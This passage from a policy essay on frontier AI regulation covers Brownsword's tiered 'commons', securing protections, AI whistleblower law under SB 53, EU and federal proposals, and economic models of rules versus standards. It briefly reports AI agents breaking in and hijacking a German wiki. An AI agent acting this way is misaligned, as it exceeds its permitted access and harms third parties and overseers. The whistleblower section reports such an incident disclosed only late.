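| Leaked medical records | Second or third, possibly first | People keep whatever privacy they need to develop as individuals. | Whether any further privacy is a fundamental right or an interest to weigh |
| Unpaid use of novels | Usually third | Nothing | Payment, licences, a ban or an exemption for AI training |

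The risk from the pathogen takes priority, and the regulator may not offset it against the model's commercial value or its usefulness to other users. A parliament could not authorise the release by majority vote either. The first tier covers more than threats to humanity's existence. Brownsword's list includes protection from assault and disease, so the tier would also cover an attack that killed fifty people.

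Privacy is harder to place. *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* considers three possibilities. If people need private space to develop as individuals, privacy belongs to the commons, the first tier, and they can't reasonably vote it away. A community might instead make privacy one of its defining rights, in the second tier. Otherwise it is an ordinary interest, in the third tier, and the acceptable balance may change over time. A few leaked records probably raise a second- or third-tier question. There would be a much stronger case for applying the first tier to an AI model that let a government infer everyone's private opinions from their messages.

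Suppose the developer proposes to read every conversation to catch people who want help with pathogens. If nothing less intrusive would work, the ranking favours monitoring wherever privacy is in the second or third tier. But if the monitoring destroys the private space that agency needs, the conflict is within the first tier. Brownsword allows people to compromise one part of the commons to protect a more important part, but doesn't rank the parts, and admits that conflicts within a tier need more work.

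The tiers determine what a regulator may trade away, but they leave open most of what the developer has to do. "Do no harm to the commons" is a demanding rule that gives few specifics. A legislator who agreed that the pathogen risk was non-negotiable could still pass either a minimal law requiring a published safety plan or a substantive one prescribing tests and safeguards. The choice would depend on which law was more likely to remove the threat, which can't be determined from the ranking.

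### Other uses of natural law for digital technology

*Why and How the State Should Regulate the Internet* (2025), a chapter in a volume on digital human rights, builds on Fuller instead. Fuller's eight requirements presuppose people who can understand rules and take responsibility for following them. The chapter adds his view that people become capable agents and make law together by communicating. Disinformation and manipulation prevent them from reaching shared understandings, so the state has a duty to regulate the internet. But governments also spread falsehoods and censor critics, so the regulator needs constraints too.

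The chapter proposes three levels of regulation. Platforms write and enforce codes of conduct in discussion with their users, and the state penalises serious failures. Independent bodies monitor both the platforms and the government. The state coordinates the system, responds to grave threats such as riots, and prosecutes crimes. The middle level can fail, as in South Korea, where the communications standards commission describes itself as a private organisation but the president appoints all nine members. Public pressure can still work. In 2015 the commission withdrew an order blocking an adult cartoon site after an outcry.

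The chapter uses a procedural theory to justify extensive powers, including the power to remove accurate but misleading information. Officials could easily stretch the category of "misleading", and it fits poorly with Fuller's own demand for clarity. The theory supports such broad powers because Fuller's aim is communication that builds shared understanding, which requires much more than survival does.

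Weng and Izumo's 2019 paper, *Natural Law and its Implications for AI Governance*, drew on two supplementary principles from the natural law tradition to ask whether natural law could narrow the gap between soft law and hard law on AI. At the time, there was plenty of soft law, or non-binding guidance, from bodies such as the EU and the engineers' association IEEE, but little binding law. Since then, the EU and several American states have narrowed the gap through ordinary legislation.

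*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate AI because AI may threaten humanity's existence. It criticises existing initiatives for dealing only with separate risks such as privacy, cybersecurity and consumer safety. In Brownsword's terms, regulators had addressed the lower tiers and neglected the first. That criticism is weaker now that SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, although a state statute falls well short of an international obligation.

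### Who decides what belongs to the commons

Someone still has to identify the non-negotiable conditions. In 2019 Brownsword complained that Britain had no standard procedure for the first review of a new technology, so chance largely determined whether a committee, a court or Parliament dealt with it. Even for in vitro fertilisation, which Britain is often praised for handling well, the statute came in 1990, six years after the inquiry committee's report. Frontier developers now release several generations of models in less time than that.

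Brownsword proposed a standing national body to guard the commons and help the community decide what kind of society it wanted, though he conceded that a fully adequate one might be "an impossible dream". Courts would check whether regulators' measures were compatible with the commons. Stewards with some independence from politicians would oversee the commons internationally. He expected superpowers to block some of the stewards' efforts and rogue states to ignore them.

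Brownsword's *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* (2025) gives courts a larger role. Ideally, judges would refer questions about the commons, which he now calls "foundational conditions", to designated stewards. Since no stewards exist, anyone should be able to raise these questions before any court, and the court should arguably decide them.

Brownsword's example is a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Switzerland's inadequate response to climate change had breached the right to private and family life. He preferred the majority's view to the dissent but thought the court should instead have reasoned that the right depends on a habitable environment, which states must protect whether or not any treaty recognises that duty. He made a similar criticism of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which protects human rights, democracy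 and the rule of law without separately protecting the conditions that all three need. Someone who fears an existential threat from AI may therefore have to present the case as a complaint about privacy.

If every court heard these claims, outsiders could challenge a dangerous model. But the same article observes that judges typically have neither the mandate nor the resources to manage technological change. A judge deciding whether a model threatens the commons would need test results that the developer may hold or may never have produced. Courts in two countries could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and Brownsword offers no way to settle the disagreement while there are no stewards.

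Lucy's review imagines an earlier check in a mock history written from the year 2061, in which some countries hold each new bill for a cooling-off period and audit its effects on the commons and the rule of law. The auditors, whose motto is "is your law really necessary?", also examine technological controls proposed by governments or companies. Such an audit could catch a bad AI safeguard before millions of people used it, though the auditors would need much the same technical evidence as the judge.

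### Whether the first tier stays minimal

Brownsword's first tier could easily grow. If it includes all available medical treatment, decisions about hospital budgets become non-negotiable. If it includes self-esteem and trust, a regulator could object to a cruel advertisement or an unreliable chatbot on first-tier grounds.

The 2021 chapter describes a real case that is hard to classify. A Californian hospital used a robot with a doctor on its screen to tell a patient, Ernest Quintana, that he would soon die, which shocked his family. Brownsword asks whether the family simply preferred a human messenger, or whether the episode offended the community's values or even threatened the commons. He leaves the question open, so the family's complaint could count either as one interest among many or as an absolute bar to the practice.

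Brownsword's 2025 list looks shorter. It consists of respect for planetary boundaries (limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's natural systems), peaceful coexistence and a context that supports human agency. He insists that these conditions must be neutral between people's purposes and are not a blueprint for a good society. Neutrality excludes some things, such as a particular copyright regime, but it doesn't keep the list short, because health, education and reliable information help people with almost any purpose.

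Gewirth's work suggests a better limit. He ranked the conditions of agency by how much action depends on them, so being alive comes before being well educated. A legislator could make only the most basic conditions non-negotiable and leave the rest to ordinary politics. For frontier AI, that would mean starting with protection from mass death, which most people would support whatever they thought of the wider theory.

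Keeping agency in the first tier is useful in practice because it makes regulators consider what people lose when controls remove choices. Brownsword calls such controls "technological management". Examples include a car that cannot exceed the speed limit and, arguably, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, concludes that replacing legal rules with these controls would reduce the amount of agency in the world. The loss seems trivial when a model refuses to help with a pathogen, but it would be more serious if models used by a billion people quietly steered them away from any choice that a regulator disliked.

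### Strict ranking when threats are uncertain

Regulators of frontier AI often don't know which tier is at stake, which makes the ranking harder to apply. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 billion of benefits a year and has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping someone start a pandemic. If any chance of first-tier harm outranks every lower-tier benefit, the regulator must forbid the release. By the same reasoning, regulators would have to forbid microbiology textbooks, and they would almost never get to consider the second and third tiers.

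A regulator could ignore risks below some threshold, perhaps one in ten thousand. But the first step, choosing the threshold, would still require weighing safety against what people lose by going without the model.

There may also be first-tier interests on both sides. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 2 million people, an expected loss of 200 lives, but would also speed up vaccine research enough to save an expected 300. Protection from disease is part of the commons, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer release or delay. The regulator has to compare probabilities and numbers of lives, and may reasonably give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome.

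Brownsword argued in 2021 that existential threats call for "precaution and zero risk", since losing some valuable technologies is better than losing the conditions for enjoying any of them. This is persuasive if the threat is real and delay sacrifices only convenience or profit, but much less helpful if people would also die because of the delay. In 2019 he had approvingly quoted a principle that AI researchers adopted at a meeting in Asilomar, California, calling for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact depends on probability, so that principle supports proportionate precautions and does not require zero risk.

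The later work keeps both concerns but doesn't settle how to trade them off. *Law's Imperfect Governance* (Brownsword, 2025) warns that a breakdown of governance could lead to existential threats, while technological fixes could diminish human agency. *Five conversations* treats the misuse of powerful new tools as a threat to humanity, but it gives neither a probability threshold nor a rule for conflicts within the first tier. *The future of governance* (Brownsword, 2024), an introductory book, asks how people can benefit from new technology without compromising the essential conditions for life and coexistence. Döker's (2025) review, *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance*, notes that the book doesn't examine its key concepts in depth.

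Strict ranking therefore works best when a threat is well established, for example when testers have watched a model guide novices through most of the steps to making a pathogen. A regulator can stop that model's release without estimating the danger precisely. If nobody has tested the model, the regulator can't tell whether it raises a first-tier question. This is a strong reason to make testing for dangerous capabilities a necessary condition.

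## The argument that some protections secure the conditions themselves

A law can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, but the regulator then relies on what the developers choose to report. If nobody else can tell a quiet year from a concealed accident, developers can ignore the requirement. This problem suggests a general argument for writing some protections into law:

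1. The law requires a condition, C.
2. In practice, C holds reliably only if a protection, P, is in place.
3. P does not reliably arise by itself.
4. A law that requires C and leaves P to chance therefore undermines its own requirement.

The argument works only if steps 2 and 3 are both true. Testing a model takes electricity, but developers buy electricity anyway, so legislators don't need to require them to. A national prize for safety research might never exist without a law, but developers can test their models without the prize.

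The argument should appeal to people who favour short laws, because it begins with a condition they already accept. They can't reasonably rely on C while leaving out P, which C needs. If they think P's drawbacks are too great, they could drop C, or keep it and admit that it will often fail.

### Shue on security and subsistence

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) applied this reasoning to human rights. Shue argued that some rights are basic, meaning that nobody can enjoy any other right without them. These include physical security, such as freedom from murder, torture and assault, and subsistence, which covers clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Many people had treated free speech and freedom of assembly as genuine rights but saw adequate food as only a goal for governments.

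The argument depends on what it means to enjoy a right. For Shue, a right justifies a demand that society guarantee something against "standard threats", the common and predictable dangers it can do something about. Suppose a town permits public meetings but lets a gang beat up anyone who attends. The residents have permission to meet but no guarantee that they can. Hunger can have the same effect, since a landowner who controls the district's only food can keep tenants away from a meeting by threatening to withhold it.

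Critics object that this claims too much, because people can exercise one right while lacking another. Hungry people do hold meetings, and dissidents speak out in countries where the police may torture them. Shue replies that these people exercise a freedom without enjoying it as a right, because it lasts only as long as their courage or luck does. This is convincing when lacking one thing gives somebody power over the person who lacks it, as with the landowner, but less convincing otherwise, since a hungry defendant might still get a fair trial from an honest court.

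### Ely on the democratic process

John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) is about when American judges should strike down laws passed by elected legislatures. Ely thought judges should protect the rights that a fair democratic process needs, such as voting and political speech, and should intervene when a majority disadvantages a minority out of prejudice. He compared the judge to a referee, who enforces the rules without choosing the winner, and he didn't want judges to impose their own views about which values are fundamental.

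Ely's theory gives a particularly good reason for step 3. Politicians who won under unfair rules have little incentive to change them. By the early 1960s, Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although much of its population had moved to the cities. Redrawing them would have required legislators from the overrepresented rural districts to vote away their own power. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear a challenge to the districts.

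The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe objected that nobody can identify a fair process without relying on substantive values. To decide which minorities have suffered unfair treatment, for example, a judge needs a view about how people ought to treat them. Ely had considered burglars, an unpopular group whom the criminal law disadvantages. He thought courts need not protect them, because laws against burglary have an obvious purpose besides hurting burglars.

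That test helps, but Tribe seems right that Ely's theory presupposes political equality. Ely's defenders can reply that judges who rely on one widely shared value have much less freedom than judges who may enforce any value they think important. Similarly, drafters of safety laws can't choose securing protections without making some value judgements, but they have fewer options if they start from a condition the law already contains.

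### Why a disclosure duty depends on staff

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Here the condition is accurate disclosure, and the protection is legal protection for staff who contradict a false disclosure or supply a missing one. An official who receives a false report usually has nothing to compare it with, while the developer's staff may know it is false.

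Developers have little reason to give their staff a secure right to contradict them, much as Tennessee's legislators had little reason to redraw their districts. They also have unusual power over their staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that shares make up much of the pay at many leading developers, and that employees often can't sell them until the company arranges a sale. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage.

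Later that year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn". According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, they complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. A disclosure duty partly solves this problem. Once the law requires a developer to report incidents, hiding one is illegal, and existing whistleblower law may protect an employee who reveals it.

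According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general labour law, which covers every industry, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency. SB 53 would therefore have had some securing protection even without a whistleblower clause. A state without such a general law would have to write that protection into its AI statute.

### Who has protection, and for which reports

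The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced. It draws on LawAI's analysis of SB 53, a guide to the directive on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues' *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), which assesses the federal bill.

| | California | EU | Federal bill |
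|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Any employee, for violations of law; only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| **Which disclosures** | Violations of law, including SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Violations of federal law related to AI; substantial and specific dangers to which the company failed to respond appropriately |
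| **To whom** | Government, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |
| **Remedies** | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | A ban on retaliation, with penalties that each country sets | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages; no fines |

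In California, the hardest question is who may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI says this wording could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Courts may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

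The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties applies here too. An employee who expects a model to kill forty people has no specific protection under SB 53 for saying so, unless the developer has also broken the law. This gap matters because employees may be the state's only source of specific warnings before harm occurs. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that developers need not report the specifics of a risk until it has caused harm.

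The law is stronger once an employee gets to court. Under the statutory text on FindLaw, a covered employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The judge can order temporary relief and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. The $10,000 fine is much less of a deterrent, because a company with annual revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, takes in that amount about every ten and a half minutes.

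The federal bill would protect contractors and cover dangers well below California's threshold. But Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, warn that a company could defend itself by citing almost any response it had made to the danger. They also note that the bill's protection for reporting illegal conduct covers only violations of federal law. An employee who reported a missing SB 53 filing, but no wider danger, would have to rely on state law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

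The EU began protecting whistleblowers after some of the duties this protection supports had taken effect. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, protection against retaliation did not automatically extend to reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. Until then, whistleblowers relied mainly on the confidentiality of the EU's reporting tool. Enforcement began on the same date, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so staff gained protection when regulators could first act on their reports. Some member states may still be slow to apply this protection.

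California's law and the federal bill do not extend whistleblower protection to some of the outsiders who test models. Researchers at an independent evaluator may discover that a developer has published only the favourable results, but they have no employment claim against the developer because they work for the evaluator. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, SB 53's final text also omits many job roles, and legislators removed a provision on third-party audits. Legislators therefore weakened two ways of checking what a developer reports.

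It also matters who receives a report. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

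The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock as saying that no law he knows of protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that probably none should. The researchers feared that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from raising concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, since colleagues may not know which conversations led to the firings.

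### Whether protection increases reporting

Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53, or the EU directive's extension to AI, has led more AI staff to report problems. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. If so, a law that only lets whistleblowers defeat such an agreement in court won't help the many employees who stay silent because they think it binds them.

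The federal bill has this weakness. Sayidali and colleagues would copy a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that bans companies from imposing such agreements at all. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it requires developers to tell those employees their rights. Both measures address the ignorance that the government report found, though mostly for covered employees.

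*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, provides some indirect evidence from alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, which suggests that rewards increase reporting. But health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and the comparison provides little evidence about protection without a reward.

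A narrow definition of who is covered can also defeat a whistleblower law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. AI developers rely heavily on contractors and outside testers, so a law that protects only employees could easily create a similar problem.

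### An invented example with five employees

Suppose five employees know of an incident that their company has not reported. If each independently has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one speaks up is about 23%. If protection raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance that at least one speaks up would be about 83%. At 5% each, about 35 employees would have to know of the incident for the chance to reach 83%.

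These probabilities affect whether the company has reason to report. Suppose the company would lose $500,000 in business by reporting, and would certainly pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million if anyone spoke up. The expected penalty for concealment is about $230,000 without protection and $830,000 with it, so protection makes reporting the cheaper choice. But if reporting would cost $5 million, concealment would be cheaper even if someone were sure to speak up, so the disclosure duty would also need a larger penalty.

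The result also depends on the employees acting independently. If all five respond in the same way to a threatening email, so that either everyone speaks or nobody does, the chance that anyone speaks remains 5% or 30%. The company can also lower the chance by telling fewer people. If only two employees know, a 30% probability for each gives about a 51% chance that at least one speaks. The arithmetic shows that a modest change in individual willingness can greatly affect the chance that someone speaks, but the increase from 5% to 30% is invented, and legislators would need evidence that the law produces such a change.

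### When a protection is needed

Many protections help without being necessary. Kokotajlo spoke out without much legal protection, and MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon publicly criticised unsafe practices while resigning from Anthropic in September, so legal protection isn't strictly necessary for someone to speak. Step 2 makes the weaker claim that accurate disclosure isn't *reliable* without protection, and Shue's reply about the dissidents supports it. A regulator can't plan on finding an employee willing to lose a job or a fortune. But legislators have to decide how much reliability they need. A 23% chance of exposure might be enough for a form filed late but seems far too low for a stolen model.

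Another protection might also serve the same purpose. Nolan describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The company reportedly knew about it for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had. Outsiders could find that incident because it happened on a public website, but an accident inside a company's test environment may leave them nothing to find. An evaluator with access to the company could look there, but would still depend partly on staff to explain the systems. Korbak, for example, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation.

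The argument can also justify almost anything. Employees with large mortgages may be afraid to lose their jobs, so one could call affordable housing in San Francisco a condition of accurate safety reports. To prevent this, anyone who wants to add a protection should have to do three things:

1. Name the condition that the law already requires.
2. Show how that condition fails without the protection, preferably with real cases.
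3. Show that no lighter substitute works, meaning one that costs less or restricts people less.

Affordable housing fails on the third point, because back pay and reinstatement address the same fear much more cheaply.

Protection for any employee who tells the government about a false or missing disclosure passes fairly easily, because the condition is in the statute, staff have obvious reasons to stay silent, and outside researchers can discover only some incidents. Regular outside audits might reduce the need for this protection, but they would be a heavier duty. Where general labour law already provides it, as in California, step 3 of the original argument fails and the AI statute need not repeat it.

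This argument supports protecting outside evaluators only if the law gives their work a role. If officials rely on evaluators' results, a developer that can cut off the access of an evaluator who criticizes it can also influence what officials learn. Protecting evaluators may still be wise without such a role.

Protecting disclosures to the press or private groups is harder to justify, since an employee can usually go to the government at less risk to trade secrets and security. But reporting to the government works only if the government acts. LawAI notes that the California office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure only when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when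 the danger is imminent and serious. This version is much more likely to pass the test, because it applies only where reporting to the government has failed or probably would.

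## Economic models and experiments on general and detailed rules

Legislators who decide to require a protection must still choose between a rule and a general standard. Economists have modelled the costs of each, and researchers in law, psychology and accounting have run experiments on how people respond to them.

### Kaplow's model of rules and general standards

The best-known economic model comes from *Rules Versus Standards*, by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires in a particular situation. Whoever writes a rule does this once, before anyone acts. Under a general standard, everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court would accept, often with a lawyer's help, and the court has to work it out again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore cost more to write and general standards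 cost more to use, so the choice depends largely on how often people will use the law.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, while a general standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 4*n*. Both total 130 at 30 uses. If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every year, it needs about 30 uses a year to be worth writing.

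Frontier AI has few developers and changes fast, and both facts seem to favour general standards. Suppose a law covers eight developers, each of which releases three models a year and transfers its model weights between computers 50 times a year. Each release counts as one use of a duty to test, and each transfer counts as one use of a duty to get approval. The table shows the costs in the first year.

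| Duty | Uses | Cost of a rule | Cost of a general standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release (rule written once a year) | 24 | 124 | 106 |
| Test before release (rule rewritten every three months) | 24 | 424 | 106 |
| Get approval for each transfer of weights (rule written once a year) | 400 | 500 | 1,610 |

A general standard costs less than a detailed rule for testing, especially if the rule would need frequent revision. But a detailed rule costs much less for transfers, even though it applies to the same eight companies, because they make transfers all the time.

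The cost of each use also matters, because deciding what counts as reasonable testing for a new frontier model could take experts months. If each use of the general standard cost 20 instead of 4, the rule would be cheaper from the fifth use. A small number of developers is therefore only weak evidence in favor of a general standard.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. A speed limit that varies with the weather, the vehicle and the time of day is a complicated rule. A general standard can be simple to apply if, for instance, judges only ask whether the driver was going faster than the surrounding traffic. People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a general standard applied in a sophisticated way. Legislators could write a sophisticated rule instead if they had the necessary information and were willing to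 pay for it.

### What a count of uses leaves out

The table includes the cost of making decisions but not the harm from wrong ones. Kaplow did consider how well each kind of law guides behaviour, and thought people were more likely to follow a rule they could look up in advance than a standard whose content was decided afterwards. For most laws, such differences are modest and average out over many cases, but a single catastrophic error could outweigh all the costs in the table.

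Suppose each unit of cost is $10,000. In the first row, the rule then costs $180,000 more than the general standard, or $7,500 for each of the 24 releases. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property damage, the rule justifies its extra cost if it lowers the chance of one by at least about 1 in 133,000 per release. An outdated rule could just as easily raise the chance by that much. Nobody can estimate such small differences, so counting uses is a reasonable way to choose between a rule and a standard for routine duties, but not for duties meant to prevent catastrophe.

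Mistakes also spread differently under a detailed rule than under a general standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rule omits a vital test, in which case all eight developers skip it. Under a general standard, suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of overlooking the test. The average number of developers who skip it is the same, but the chance that at least one does is now 57%. If one bad release is enough for a catastrophe, the rule is much safer. Developers know their own models, though, and may notice dangers that legislators miss. Each would have to cut its own chance of an oversight to about 1.3% for the general standard to be as safe as the rule.

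The simple model also assumes that everyone knows what precautions cost, but developers know far more about this than regulators do. Under a general standard, a developer can exaggerate the cost of a precaution to make skipping it look reasonable, and can do so again for each new AI model. With a detailed rule, developers can make these arguments only while officials are drafting it, though they will lobby hard then.

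### Diver's test for how precise a rule should be

Nine years before Kaplow, the law professor Colin Diver examined the precision of legal requirements more closely in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* and identified three qualities. A transparent rule uses words that everyone in its audience understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply to a real situation, and a congruent rule produces the results its author wanted.

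Diver's example was a rule on when airline pilots must retire. Ideally, pilots would stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them. Diver considered three wordings of the rule, and the table pairs each with an invented equivalent for AI.

| Pilots | Frontier models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60. | Nobody may release a model trained with more than 10^27 operations. | It stops some safe cases and allows some dangerous ones. |
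| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. | People disagree about what is unreasonable. |
| Nobody may fly who falls into a disqualifying category in tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. | Nobody may release a model that falls into a disqualifying category in tables of test scores, safeguards and types of user. | It is laborious to apply. |

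Adding exceptions rarely solves the problem. An exemption for healthy sixty-year-old pilots would be vague. An exemption for those who could lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable, such as age and alertness, also helps little unless the list specifies how much each one counts. Adding a list of factors to a duty of care in an AI law would probably bring a similarly small gain in clarity.

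The age limit was a real rule that American regulators adopted in 1959, and Congress raised the age to 65 only in 2007. A badly fitting rule can last a long time if changing it takes more effort than leaving it alone.

Diver proposed choosing the wording with the greatest net benefit to society, taking into account how many people comply, how often the rule gives the wrong result, and how much it costs to write and to apply. Which of these matters most depends on the rule. Clear wording is especially valuable where violations are harmful and easy to hide, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. It also helps agencies that must decide many cases. Where misclassification has very serious consequences, the rule should be flexible or intricate.

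Frontier AI gives reasons for both clear rules and closely fitted ones. A developer can easily hide an internal accident, so the duty to report one should be clear and have a fixed deadline. A decision to release a model depends on many facts about the model and its safeguards, and a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences, so that duty should fit the circumstances more closely, even if its wording is less clear. Similarly, Diver noticed that agencies tended to use vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, partly because licensing requires officials to predict how someone will behave. But a vague rule can still fit badly because officials can misinterpret it, and making it more precise may just replace their errors with the drafter's.

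Laws can also be vague because agreement is difficult to reach. Diver expected bodies with many members, such as legislatures, to prefer open-ended wording, particularly if fewer people will fill in the details later. A vague AI statute may therefore reflect what its sponsors could get through the legislature more than what they thought would work.

### Why measuring one task can harm another

Inspectors can check some parts of a developer's safety work much more easily than others. Employers have the same problem with their staff, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The paper begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In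 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found to have given students the answers.

In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. Suppose there are two, and the employer can measure only the first. If the measurement is accurate, the best reward for an extra unit of measured work is

*reward* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 15. If *k* is 0.4, the best reward is 4, below the 10 that the work is worth. If *k* is 0.8, the best reward is −2, so the employer should discourage the measured work. But if the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be higher than 10. When the measurement is unreliable and the worker dislikes risk,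 the best reward is closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. They assumed a contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and will divide it however the homeowner wants. They also assumed the job is worthless without some attention to detail, which nobody can measure. A bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all effort into speed, so the homeowner does best with a fixed fee.

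This is a serious objection to detailed safety checklists. Suppose a law lists twenty tests and fines any developer that omits one. Staff who might have looked for unforeseen dangers will run the twenty tests instead. The developer might even train its model to do well on them, which would be close to what happened in Greenville.

But the objection applies equally to a minimal law that requires only documents. An inspector can see whether a safety framework covers all ten headings but not how hard anyone looked for dangers. Suppose a safety team has 1,000 hours before a release and, without any law, would spend 100 on documents and 900 on an open-ended search for dangers. Under the checklist, it might spend 100 hours on documents, 600 on the listed tests and 300 on the search. Under the documents-only law, it might spend 400 on documents and 600 on the search. The documents-only law leaves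 more time for the search, but the checklist produces results from 600 hours of testing. Legislators couldn't say which law was better without knowing how useful those tests were.

A rich developer can hire more people, which makes *k* smaller. People who write reports would be easier to hire than people who can discover a new kind of danger, so some displacement is likely.

The result about home renovation depends on the contractor having no strong reason to rush, so it may not support leaving AI developers alone. A frontier developer can earn a great deal by releasing a model before its competitors do, and a law that requires nothing leaves that incentive in place.

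Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict competing activities most strictly when the main work is hard to measure. For example, salespeople on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during the day because the commission already motivates them to sell, while an official on a fixed salary needs tighter rules. Legislators could apply this by setting a minimum period between the end of training and release, so that developers gain less time by cutting safety work short. In their model, employers do better when they give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have one team run the required tests and another, with a protected budget, search for dangers that are not on the list.

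Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. On their account, the companies kept incentives weak so that managers would look after hard-to-measure things, such as the restaurant's long-term value. This evidence is about how companies pay people, though, and regulators have less control over a developer's rewards than an employer has over a manager's.

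### Experiments in which specific rules worked better

Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015) ran five studies for *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* and found that specific rules led to ethical decisions more reliably than general ones, seemingly because specific rules made it harder for people to rationalise doing wrong. They ruled out the explanations that people feared punishment or couldn't see how the general rule applied.

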